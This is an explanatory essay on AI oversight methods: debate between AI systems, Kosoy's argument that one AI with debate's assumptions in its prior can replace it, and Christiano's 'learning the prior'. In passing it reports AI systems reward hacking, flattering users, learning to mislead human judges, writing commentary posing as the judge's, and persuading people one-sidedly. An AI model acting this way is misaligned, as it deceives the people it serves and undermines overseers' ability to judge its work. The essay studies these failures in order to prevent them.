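# Replacing a debate between AI systems with a single AI that has the debate's assumptions built in

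## What debate is for, and what it means to build an assumption into an AI

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems to give honest answers to questions that their human supervisors could not settle alone. Two AI players argue against each other, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that player. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the rules and the reasons for hoping that the game favours true answers. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check.

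In 2019 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that a single AI could replace two or more AIs debating each other if its designers built into it the assumptions about human judgement that make debate safe.

### How verdicts become rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In a game like Go, the rules determine the reward. Most tasks people want an AI to do have no such rules, so developers base the reward on somebody's opinion. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. It gives the model a prompt, rates the responses the model writes, and updates the model towards the higher-rated ones.

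Asking a person to rate every attempt would cost far too much. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by training a second network to predict the human. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the better clip of each pair. The second network learned to give the clips total rewards r₁ and r₂ so that the probability of a person preferring the first came out as

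exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

The AI then trained on these predicted rewards, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When another AI gives the verdicts instead, it is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

Both methods depend on the judge being able to recognize good work. Anyone can tell whether a robot landed a backflip, even though hardly anyone could steer its many joints through one. With a long proof or a large computer program, the judge may be unable to tell whether the work is good, because the flaw is too subtle to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe the problem as a gap between three rewards: whether the answer is correct, whether a person short of time rates it as correct,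 and what an automatic stand-in for that person predicts. Training raises the predicted rating, which improves correctness only to the extent that the three rewards agree. Where they differ, the AI can engage in reward hacking, which means raising its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

This happened in a widely used product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. It is less clear how much ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Wen and colleagues reported that after training, human evaluators accepted 65% of wrong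 answers on a reading task, up from 41%. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then found, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that the training code had cut the stories so short that some 86–88% of the examples no longer held enough information to answer the question. They re-ran one setting with the text restored and a newer model, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They dispute Wen and colleagues' measurement but accept that the incentive to mislead is real.

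An AI judge has its own weaknesses, especially when it is less capable than the model it judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a model with no opponent began writing commentary presented as the judge's.

### The debate game

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a person asking where to go on holiday. Two players, Alice and Bob, both see the question and each give an answer. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. A judge who heard only these answers would pick Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. The players then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that might change the judge's mind. The judge then decides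 who gave the most useful true information.

In a debate, whatever one player gains, the other loses. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and an AI judge votes eight times on whether her final answer is right. Alice's reward, r, is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r, so if six votes go her way, she receives 0.75 and he receives 0.25. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both players whenever both look honest, but objected that nobody can define honesty in advance, so the two could collude on a consistent pair of lies.

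Neither player has to defend a falsehood, though, because each chooses what to argue for, and both may give the same answer. But a player can't change answers partway through. If Alice had responded to Bali with "no, wait, Hawaii", she would have lost, because Bali was already a good enough reply to her original answer, Alaska.

That rule keeps the debate short, though it looks harsh. The full case for one destination over another branches into weather, beaches, cost, paperwork and objections to every point under each, which is more than the judge could read. A debate follows one path through these branches. Each player is looking for the other's weakest point, so the path should run through the place where the argument is most likely to fail. If the argument holds there, the judge has some evidence that the parts nobody discussed hold too.

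Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. If the claim holds, they hope that play will settle at an equilibrium where both players tell the truth as convincingly as they can and neither could do better by changing strategy alone. If it fails, and the judge still believes a well-made lie after seeing it refuted, the game rewards lying. Any guarantee about debate therefore rests on an assumption about the judge. A typical one is that the judge decides correctly if at least one debater is honest, which doesn't cover debates between two liars.

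Once training through debate has taught a model to open with answers that withstand an opponent's objections, users can take its opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

### Consultancy and group discussion

Researchers test whether the opponent contributes anything by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer before the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for instance, the consultant tries to persuade the judge, who asks questions to draw out the truth. A consultant arguing for Bali would have no reason to mention the passport.

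In this comparison, some experimenters tell the consultant which answer to defend, so it sometimes has to argue for something it would never have proposed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, think this can make consultancy look worse than it is. They use open consultancy instead, where the AI works out its own answer and then argues for it.

In a separate line of research, also called debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and perhaps vote, to get more questions right. This kind of debate has no winner, no weaker judge to protect and usually no training. The results have been mixed. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that accuracy can fall as the discussion goes on. This is a reason for caution about group discussion, but it has little bearing on whether opposed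 rewards keep a debater honest before a judge.

### Priors and updating

A prior is the set of probabilities that an AI gives, before it sees any evidence, to different ways the world might be, including what the human might be like. For example, an AI might have to choose between two ways of repairing a machine, only one of which will work, and be able to ask a human adviser. Its prior gives an 80% chance that the adviser is reliable and picks the right repair 95% of the time, and a 20% chance that the adviser guesses and is right half the time. Before hearing the advice, the AI expects it to be right with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86.

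Now the adviser makes a mistake. The AI uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs. It multiplies the probability of each type of adviser by how often that type errs, then rescales the results to add up to one. A reliable adviser errs 5% of the time, which gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. A guesser errs half the time, which gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The probability that the adviser is reliable drops to 0.04 / 0.14, or about 29%, and the AI's trust in the next piece of advice drops from 86% to 63%. After a second mistake, the probability that the adviser is reliable would be about 4%.

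Suppose, however, that the adviser has the two repairs mixed up and is wrong nine times in ten. The prior gave this possibility zero probability, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. After a hundred pieces of advice, the AI will be almost certain that the adviser is guessing. It will ignore the advice, even though choosing the other repair would have worked nine times in ten. Such a prior is misspecified because it gives no probability to how the human actually behaves.

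Building an assumption into an AI here means giving all or nearly all of the prior probability to worlds in which the assumption is true. For debate, those are worlds in which the human would reach the right verdict after hearing two debaters, at least one of them honest. An AI that starts out certain of this can never learn otherwise. Even an AI with some doubt may have little to learn from, because updating in the repair example relied on finding out afterwards which repair had worked. Scalable oversight is for questions where often nobody finds out the right answer, and on those the AI has to rely mostly on its prior.

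Working systems already contain small assumptions of this kind. When Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward predictor, they assumed a 10% chance that the human had answered at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is obviously better. This assumption caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95% (90% from attentive answers, plus half of the 10% from random ones), however much the clips differ in quality. The designers set the 10% beforehand rather than measuring it for each rater, and it affected what the system could conclude from every answer.

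### Inferring what people want

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which assumptions about people matter most. It looks for the reward that would explain observed behaviour, so an AI could use it to work out what people want by watching them. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and looks for behaviour that earns it.

A man who buys a lottery ticket every week may enjoy the suspense and think it well worth the price, or he may want to be rich and misjudge the odds. His purchases look the same either way, but an AI trying to help him should act quite differently in each case.

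*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't determine what a person wants. It describes a person by a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, whether well or badly. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The same behaviour fits someone who pursues a goal perfectly, someone who wants the opposite and always picks the worst available action, and someone who wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. These explanations predict identical behaviour, so watching for longer won't separate them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because the absurd ones are about as simple as the sensible one,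 or simpler. Inferring what a person wants therefore also requires an assumption, from outside the data, about how well people choose.

In practice, researchers assume either that people choose optimally or that they are noisily rational, meaning that they make mistakes but make serious ones less often. The formula for comparing clips assumes noisy rationality. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) treats all the common models of human choice as misspecified and holds that no realistic model will ever be entirely free of the problem. Researchers therefore have to choose among assumptions that are wrong in different ways, and it matters how much harm each does when it fails. Kosoy's argument uses another candidate, an assumption about debate: people may choose badly on their own, but they choose well after hearing a debate in which one side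 is honest. This is narrower than assuming that people choose optimally.

### Three meanings of "single-agent"

The phrase "single-agent" causes confusion here, because it can refer to the network, to the player or to the reasoning.

A single network can play both sides of a debate. It is still a debate because the two roles earn opposed rewards. Irving and colleagues suggested using the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for Alice and Bob, so that neither would outclass the other. They also considered letting each player read the other's internal activations from earlier turns, in which case "the two agents become one agent competing against itself". Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both roles, using a different prompt for each, with about half of the examples in each training batch for Alice and half for Bob.

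Consultancy has only one player, as does plain feedback training, where the judge sees only an answer. In both, that player is rewarded for its answer, and there is no reward for finding fault with it.

A single-AI replacement for debate has one player, whose prior contains the assumptions that would make a given debate safe. The AI reasons about what the human would conclude from a debate, without holding one, and chooses its answers or advice accordingly. The dispute over whether debate needs several AIs is therefore about rewards and assumptions, and counting networks does not help settle it. The usual one-player baselines in experiments don't settle it either, because nobody has given them a prior about debates. When they learn to fool the judge, that is evidence against training with a single unopposed reward, but only indirectly against the kind of single AI Kosoy had in mind.

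## The argument that one AI can replace any protocol with several

Kosoy published her argument as a comment of a few paragraphs in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), an online discussion where researchers posted early ideas. She wanted to stop an AI adviser from manipulating the person it advised, and she thought debate could help. She explains how to use debate for this purpose with only one AI, and claims that one AI can also replace the several AIs in any other protocol.

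### Learning by teaching

The adviser belongs to an approach that Kosoy calls learning by teaching, which she had described in her research agenda the year before. The AI learns what a person values by giving advice and watching what the person does with it, without being given a score. If the person's behaviour changes permanently, the AI takes this as a sign that the advice was useful, and so as evidence of what the person wants.

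Advice helps to separate people's wishes from their mistakes. If the man who buys a lottery ticket every week stops after an AI explains the odds, he had probably misjudged them, but if he keeps buying, he probably enjoys the suspense. Kosoy thinks advice can correct much human irrationality. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her later account of her research programme, she points out that people who learn of their own irrational behaviour change it, unless it is too minor to be worth the effort. She attributes such behaviour to limited information, limited thinking power and random error rather than to what people fundamentally want.

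Learning by teaching still needs an assumption about people. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour can't reveal what a person wants applies to responses to advice, which are also behaviour. The man who gave up the lottery might have loved it and been talked out of it. Kosoy disputes their conclusion in general, but her scheme assumes that people act well once they have good advice, which is the kind of assumption they say is necessary.

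### Limiting the AI to advice a human could give

An AI that could say anything might manipulate someone and permanently change their behaviour. Kosoy's partial protection against this is delegation, in which the AI sometimes hands a decision to a human. She had developed delegation to deal with traps, which are mistakes that nobody can undo. Suppose an AI faces two doors, one leading permanently to a good place and the other to a bad one, and can't tell which is which. Trial and error won't help, because the AI can't undo a wrong choice. But if a human who knows the doors chooses for it, the AI gets through safely and learns which door was good.

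Kosoy proved several theorems about delegation, which make different assumptions about the human. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the AI can't see the reward and has to learn it from the human adviser. An AI that plans far enough ahead will obtain most of the available value, provided that one of the hypotheses in its prior is true. The adviser may make mistakes, but has to favour the best action over every other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* makes much weaker assumptions about the human, who only needs to avoid catastrophic actions and have some chance of picking a nearly optimal one. But the AI has to see the reward directly, which an AI trying to discover someone's values can't do. MIRI, the research institute where Kosoy was an associate, announced a later paper in *New paper* (2019). That paper bounds the AI's regret, which is the reward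 it loses compared with an agent that knew its environment from the start. Most earlier bounds either ruled out traps or let the AI start again after each attempt.

In learning by teaching, the AI acts by giving advice, and delegation limits the AI to advice that a human could have given. That should rule out a strange string of words that works on people like hypnosis, because no human adviser would come up with it.

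The protection depends on the human adviser's judgement staying sound in situations the AI has brought about. Someone with good judgement in familiar situations may not know which actions are catastrophic inside a nuclear reactor that the AI designed. Kosoy responded to this objection by suggesting that the adviser keep a written diary of their reasoning. An adviser would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of it, so an AI that kept to what the adviser might do would have to write the explanation too. She said the idea still needed formal analysis.

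### One-sided advice

Kosoy pointed out that delegation would not stop the AI from giving all the arguments for a position and none against it, as salespeople often do. Each argument might be true, and a human could have made any of them.

Suppose a man drives to work, and an AI adviser thinks he might care most about speed, cost or fitness, each with probability one third. The best advice would be a faster driving route if he cares about speed, the bus if cost, and a bicycle if fitness. The AI argues for cycling, mentioning the exercise and the free parking but leaving out the rain and the dangerous junction, and three months later he is still cycling.

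If fitness matters most to him, the chance that he would stick with cycling was, say, 90%. How much the AI should learn from his sticking with it depends on how often he would have done so if cycling were wrong for him. If he would have stuck with it only one time in ten, the probability that he cares most about fitness rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 82%. But if a good sales pitch would have kept him cycling eight times in ten even when he valued something else more, the probability rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8), or 36%, which is hardly more than the AI started with. An AI that assumed one time in ten when the truth was eight in ten would talk him into cycling and then become confident that cycling was what he wanted.

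Debate is an obvious remedy, since an opponent would bring up the junction. It also seems to require an opponent.

### The replacement argument

Kosoy replies that "for any protocol P involving multiple AIs, there is a protocol Q" that uses just one AI and works about as well. She briefly sketches a proof. To state the claim more exactly, let h be a full description of a person, covering what they value and how they would respond to any message. Let V(S, h) measure, from 0 to 1, how well things turn out by that person's own values when they use system S.

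1. The designers of P show that V(P, h) is at least v for every h in some set X. For debate, X is the set of people who judge well whenever at least one debater is honest.
2. They build a single AI, Q, whose prior gives all its probability to people in X.
3. Q can work out what each AI in P would have sent and send the person the same messages. Call this strategy s. The person sees exactly what P would have shown them, so V(s, h) = V(P, h).
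4. V(s, h) is therefore at least v for everyone Q considers possible, and so is its average over Q's prior.
5. Q picks the strategy with the highest average. Strategy s was available, so whatever Q picks has an average of at least v.

Q will therefore depart from P only when it expects to do better. The same steps work for protocols other than debate, such as a committee of AIs that vote or a market in which they bet. The designers do not need a deep theory of why P works, because they can define X as the set of people for whom it does. Supporters of P cannot easily object that real people are unlike those in X, because P would then lose its guarantee too.

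It does rely on several premises, most of which Kosoy's sketch leaves unstated:

- The actual person is in X. Otherwise Q's prior is misspecified, and the average it calculates may have little to do with what happens.
- Q aims at the same value that P's guarantee is about. A proof that the judge names the right winner is not yet a proof that the person ends up better off. Q also has to pursue what the person values without ever observing it directly.
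- Q can produce everything P would show the person. For debate, this means playing both sides as well as two trained debaters would, with roughly the computing power of both. It also means that P's AIs contribute only their messages. If each had private data that Q lacked, Q couldn't reproduce what they wrote.
- The person responds in the same way whoever wrote the messages. A judge who knows that two AIs have opposed rewards can learn something when one of them leaves a point unchallenged. The same silence is weaker evidence when one AI wrote both parts.
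- Q reasons well enough to find a strategy at least as good as s by the standard of its own prior.

Kosoy's own work gives a reason to worry about that last premise. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that even getting close to the best strategy is NP-hard when the world contains traps, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. But the replacement argument can work with a weaker premise. Q could keep s as its default and switch only when it found a strategy it expected to be better, even if it never found the best one.

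Small shortfalls in Q lower the guaranteed average only slightly. Suppose Q gives 1% of its prior to people outside X and picks a strategy whose average is 0.02 below the best. If v is 0.9, the average under Q's prior is still at least 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.871. This bound is weaker than P's guarantee, because it applies to the average over everyone Q considers possible, while P's applies to each person in X.

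Q can also send people any message, while P shows them only debates and so needs X to be right only about how they respond to debates. To evaluate a message that isn't a debate, Q has to rely on how its prior spreads probability among the people in X, who may all judge debates well and yet respond very differently to flattery. If the prior gives more weight to people whom flattery helps, Q may abandon debate and flatter. Its designers could prevent this by forcing Q to follow s, but the result would be P again, running inside one system.

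### Debate as an assumption about people

Kosoy says her scheme uses debate to formalise an assumption about human behaviour and doesn't implement an actual debate. She gets this assumption by modifying an older one in two steps.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people choose nearly optimally given what they want. If a man drives to work, the AI assumes that driving is about the best choice for him and infers his values from it. But he may drive out of habit, or may never have looked up the bus fare. Learning by teaching instead assumes that people choose nearly optimally when they receive optimal advice, so the AI should learn from what he does after hearing the best advice for him. The version with debate assumes that people choose nearly optimally after hearing a debate between two agents, at least one of which gives optimal advice.

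An assumption about advised choices requires less of people than one about unadvised choices, because it allows them to be wrong until someone helps them. Debate requires more of people than hearing only the best advice, because a judge has to recognise that advice while a skilled opponent argues against it. In return, the AI gains an assumption about people who have heard bad advice as well as good. Experiments are needed to test whether real judges can recognise the best advice under these conditions. Kosoy also suggests in a footnote that "optimal" could probably be replaced by whatever level of performance the AI can guarantee. The assumption would then be about achieving some value v, as in the replacement argument, rather than optimal performance.

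She compares debate with an interactive proof, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. In a classical interactive proof, an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, and no prover can convince it of a false one. Debate requires the verifier to reach the right conclusion only when at least one prover is honest. It can still settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

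The commuter example also shows how the debate assumption helps an AI learn what someone values. Each of the three possibilities again starts at one third, but now the AI sends him the best cases for cycling and for the bus. We can take "nearly optimal" to mean that he settles on the best option nine times in ten if either side recommends it. He chooses the bicycle and is still cycling months later. The chance of that was 90% if he cares most about fitness and 10% if he cares most about cost. If he cares most about speed, neither side recommended the best option, so the assumption doesn't apply and we can set the chance at 50%. The probabilities become 60% for fitness, 33% for speed and 7% for cost.

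Next, the AI sends him the cases for cycling and for the faster driving route, and he stays with the bicycle. If his two choices are independent, fitness is now at 89%, and speed and cost are at about 5% each.

The 50% was a guess, but the result hardly depends on it. Even if cycling were certain to win whenever neither side gave the best advice, fitness would still reach 80%, because cycling has now beaten the best case for each alternative. When the AI argued only for cycling, its conclusion depended almost entirely on how the man responds to bad advice, and nobody had assumed anything about that.

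This doesn't require a second AI. The man receives text through one channel, which Kosoy describes as "cheap talk", a game theory term for messages that have no effect except through what the recipient does about them. The text could be advice, or it could read as a debate. The assumption describes how he would respond to text that reads as a debate with an honest side, and one AI can write both sides. If the AI knows enough about him to predict that he would choose the bicycle after reading both cases, it can recommend the bicycle without writing the debate.

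With a single AI, honest advice depends on the AI's own goal rather than on an opponent. In an ordinary debate, the opponent makes the strongest case for the bus because it is trying to win. The single AI has to make that case itself because its goal is to find out what the man values, and a weak case would teach it little. If its goal were something else, such as increasing the number of cyclists, no opponent would be there to correct it.

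### Replies and later versions

Nobody in the thread replied to the argument, but another discussion there is relevant to where a set such as X would come from. Asked whether powerful AI needs proofs of safety, Kosoy said that researchers should aim for a mathematical model in which they can prove that the AI is safe, then check the model's assumptions by other means, including neuroscience, evolutionary biology and experiments with AI. Another participant found this very optimistic but had no strong argument against it. Kosoy took the same view in 2023, writing in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that a proof reduces the problem to becoming confident in a model's assumptions. By that standard, the replacement argument leaves the hardest part of the work undone, because someone still has to find out whether people judge debates well.

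Kosoy later developed a scheme she called dialogic reinforcement learning, and for a time considered it the most promising approach to alignment. The AI asks the user questions in a formal language, such as how probable a statement is. Few people could read such questions, so the AI attaches an explanation in ordinary language. The user decides whether to accept the explanation, then answers the question if they can. Because the explanation might be deceptive, the AI also writes a rebuttal to it. Unlike in the 2019 comment, the user reads arguments on both sides, although one AI still writes them all.

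The new scheme requires less of its users, who may leave questions unanswered, change their minds or contradict themselves. It also relies on more than debate for protection. The AI picks at random from among the good questions instead of always asking the one it rates highest. Kosoy reasons that finding a useful question takes much less searching than finding a harmful one, so an AI that searches less hard should rarely come across a harmful one.

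Kosoy also proposed a safeguard in case the assumptions in the prior turned out to be wrong. The AI would give a small probability to a world in which all of them are false and shutting down is by far the best action. Evidence against the assumptions would raise this probability, and the AI would shut itself down once the probability passed some threshold. An AI whose prior covers only X could not shut itself down this way. The safeguard works only if the evidence arrives before any serious harm. Kosoy presented it as extra protection for a system that was already close to safe.

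In the same period she found a difficulty with debate itself. She wanted a guarantee that running the AI would never leave people much worse off than not running it, even if its prior didn't include an accurate model of the user. An AI can learn how a user answers a certain kind of question by asking enough of them. But it can't establish this way that no rebuttal would ever change the user's answer, because there is always another rebuttal it hasn't tried. She concluded that this guarantee is probably unattainable if dialogic reinforcement learning needs debate. The problem also affects the 2019 argument, because the designers would have to build into the prior the assumption that a person would hold to the right answer whatever the other side said. They couldn't confirm this by testing, since it is a claim about every possible opponent.

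By 2023, Kosoy was proposing a protocol with a different basis. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes Physicalist Superimitation, which uses a theory that treats agents as part of the physical world. She designed it to learn a user's values reliably and act on them. She has since said that aligning a full superintelligence this way may be easier than aligning a more limited system.

Kosoy remained concerned about one-sided persuasion. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, she lists commitments that a project building an aligned superintelligence could make to everyone else. One is to use superhuman persuasion only to argue for valid conclusions with valid arguments, and never against the interests of the person being persuaded. A reader asked how the AI would apply this to a North Korean soldier. It could persuade him to defect and perhaps end up in a bad job, or to stay loyal and raise his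 children in a poor country. There are valid arguments for both, so the AI would need to know what the soldier values, which learning by teaching was meant to discover.

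## Training one AI to answer as a better-informed human would

In Kosoy's proposal, the designers decide what to assume about human judgement and write those assumptions into the AI. In *Learning the prior* (2020), Paul Christiano proposed learning them from people instead. People would supply samples of their judgement, and the AI would learn to answer as they would if they had absorbed everything in its training data.

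### A network's prior and a person's

Many rules fit any given set of examples, and which one training settles on depends on technical details, such as whether the training method favours small weights. These tendencies act as a prior, and Christiano objects that this prior is very different from the beliefs of a person who had studied the same examples.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) illustrates the problem with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs is on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. Two rules fit the labelled photographs equally well: a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or any picture with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. A person would dismiss the second rule at once, but a network may well learn it and then fail to recognise the huskies on grass.

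Christiano thinks honesty could fail in the same way. People can reward an AI for correct answers only on questions they can check. On those questions, an AI that tells the truth gets the same reward as one that gives whatever answer will look best to its supervisors, and the two behave differently only on questions nobody can check. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later guide to the idea, explains that he worries about the second kind of AI because it deals only in what people can verify, so it may be simpler for a network to learn.

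### Searching for notes that a person would believe

Christiano develops his method from an easy case. Suppose we have forecasts from the last few years, with their outcomes, and want answers to questions about the next few. With little data, we could pay someone to study the old forecasts and answer the new questions. If there were too many new questions, the person could answer a random sample, and a network could learn to predict their answers to the rest. The network would then only have to generalize from the sample to other questions of the same kind, because a human would already have generalized from the past to the future.

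With billions of old examples, nobody could study them all. So Christiano adds a search for z, a few pages of background notes that would let a person answer well without studying the data. For each known example, x is the question and y the right answer. The search looks for the z that maximises

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

Prior(z) is how probable a person finds the notes before seeing any data. P(y | x, z) is how probable the person finds the right answer to x, taking the notes as true. The sum runs over all the known examples. Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, sets out the procedure in steps:

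1. People judge how plausible various notes are, and how plausible various answers are if the notes are true. They can do this by comparing pairs, much as they compared clips of the simulated robot. Networks learn to predict both kinds of judgement.
2. A computer searches for the z with the highest total. The networks keep training on fresh human judgements as z changes.
3. People use the winning z to answer a random sample of the new questions.
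4. Another network learns to imitate those answers and deals with the remaining questions.

By Bayes' rule, the winning z is the set of notes that the person would find most probable after studying all the data. This prior describes the person's beliefs about the world, whereas Kosoy's describes the AI's beliefs about the person. The method still relies on an assumption about people, because it is only as good as their sense of what is plausible. Christiano suggests that researchers assume the human's priors are reasonable while they work on the machine learning, and relax that assumption later.

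Suppose the snow rule fits 100 labelled photographs slightly better than the sensible rule does, because labellers sometimes mistake another wolf-like dog for a husky but can always recognise snow.

| Notes (z) | Log prior | Log likelihood, 100 photographs | Total | Total with 300 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a picture with a lot of white in its lower half | −10 | −5 | −15 | −25 |
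| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | −2 | −8 | −10 | −26 |

The snow rule scores 3 higher than the sensible rule on fit alone, which makes it about 20 times as likely (e³). With the prior included, it scores 5 lower, so the sensible rule is about 150 times as probable (e⁵). A person who has the sensible notes will probably label a husky on grass correctly.

The last column shows a limit to this protection. The prior counts only once, while the log likelihood grows with the number of photographs, so if the snow rule keeps its small advantage on each photograph, it overtakes the sensible rule after about 270 photographs. A better z would fix this, such as notes that describe the dog and add that the huskies in this collection were all on snow. Those notes would fit well and still be believable, but the search has to find them.

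*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a search for the best instruction to give a language model detecting hate speech. Searching for accuracy alone produced a 30-word question that listed race, religion and other characteristics, with an error rate of 8.7% on the training examples and 14.1% on new ones. When the search also favoured wording to which a language model assigned a high probability, it produced "Is this hate speech?", with an error rate of 13.1% on the training examples but only 11.2% on new ones. This prior measures how natural the wording is, though, rather than whether a person would believe it, and the experiment used a single small dataset.

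Even with a perfect search, the AI could still fail on rare occasions. In the comments on Christiano's post, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined an AI that gives a catastrophic answer at random, but very rarely. If it did so once in 10,000 answers on average, it would have a 90% chance of getting through training on 1,000 human answers without a failure, and a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe over the next 10,000 questions of the same kind. Christiano agreed that his method guarantees only good average quality and that rare failures need a separate remedy. He added that without his method, people wouldn't even know which answers were bad. A related worry in *Notes on Learning the Prior* is that an AI with goals of its own might answer as people would only while doing so served those goals.

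### When the notes are too long to read

A few pages of notes would make the AI about as good as a well-briefed person. Christiano wants it to be at least as good as a network trained directly on the data, since otherwise developers would use that network. The AI could only be that good if z contained about as much as the network learns. He first imagined z as a library of books, but nobody could read a whole library to answer one question.

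His solution was to use debate or amplification. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and passes those to copies of an AI, and the AI then learns to produce the combined answer itself. In debate, two models argue about what to predict for x if everything in z is true. They quote short passages from the library, and a person judges without reading the rest. Either method would also estimate how plausible the whole library is.

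Learning the prior therefore uses debate as a component instead of replacing it. Christiano also presents it as an addition to debate, and notes that debate would have to meet a slightly higher standard, because it would have to produce the right prior as well as the right answers. Amplification would avoid having two opponents, but it assumes that people can break hard questions into easier ones, which is another claim about human judgement. The method can do without both debate and amplification only when z is short enough to read.

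Besides being long, written notes can't easily express some kinds of knowledge. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling photographs from written instructions, which would have to explain how to find an edge from the brightness of single pixels. She suggests letting z include a neural network with written labels on its parts, so that the person could rely on a part labelled "dog ears" without knowing how it works. A false label could still fit the training photographs perfectly, as it would if the snow detector were labelled a husky detector. But a person who saw that this detector responded only to snow, and not to ears or a tail, would find the label implausible and give it a low prior.

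Christiano later moved in the same direction, expecting z to be about the size of a network's weights and to have to reflect the network's structure. He set aside the question of how a person with limited time could use it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the method may then become interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network has learned by examining its insides.

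*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) provides some evidence about how much is lost by keeping what an AI learns in plain text. It gave language models tasks with flawed rewards and improved their written instructions instead of their weights. In one task, the reward favoured agreeing with the false beliefs of trusting users. The resulting instructions told the model to confirm the suspicions of users who took advice on trust and to debunk those of users who checked it. Removing such passages reduced the cheating and kept useful advice, although leftover phrases sometimes still encouraged cheating. In two of the three tasks, however, no set of instructions earned as much reward as ordinary reinforcement learning. The search also didn't use a human prior, so people could reject a bad instruction only after the search had selected it.

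### Judging a whole library

The formula for choosing z needs the probability that the notes are true as a whole. *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) discusses why this is hard to get from people. Irving gives an example with four reworded sentences that all describe a husky as a wolf-like dog, plus a fifth saying that tomatoes are usually red. Suppose a person gives each sentence a probability of 90%. The four husky sentences are either all true or all false, so the probability that all four are true is still about 90%. Adding the tomato sentence lowers it to about 81%, because the color of tomatoes has nothing to do with huskies.

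Five sentences are easy to group. But a network can produce a long chain of sentences that leads from huskies to tomatoes in tiny steps, each sentence almost equivalent to the last, with no natural place to divide them. The grouping greatly affects the probability that all the sentences are true. If a thousand statements each have a probability of 99%, the probability that all are true is 99% if they are either all true or all false, but about 0.004% if they are independent.

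People can only consider a few statements at a time, so Irving hoped that the probability of z could be computed from their judgements about groups of at most n statements. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this isn't possible in general. The statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4" each have a probability of 1/2. Any two of them, or all three, are true together only if the roll is 1, which has a probability of 1/4. If the third statement is instead "the roll is 2 or 3", the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but all three can never be true together. A dishonest debater could quote the probabilities for pairs to make an impossible set of notes look plausible.

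Rohin Shah proposed settling the probability of z by debate. If one player says 10⁻³⁰ and the other says 10⁻²⁴, they can split the text in half, pick the half they disagree about, and repeat until one sentence is left. The judge would then have to decide how probable that sentence is given everything else in the library, which would take further debate. Irving couldn't see what that debate would look like, and he took this as some evidence that no workable version exists.

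Irving at first suspected that the best form of learning the prior would be debate with cross-examination, in which a debater can question separate copies of its opponent to expose contradictions. He came to doubt this because such a debate could miss a certain kind of lie. Suppose an accident has exactly one cause out of twenty possibilities, and an AI gives each one a probability of 10% when asked about it. The probabilities add up to 200%, but a debate about one or two causes wouldn't reveal that. To score z as a whole, learning the prior would have to estimate such totals, so it would check for a kind of inconsistency that ordinary debate doesn't.

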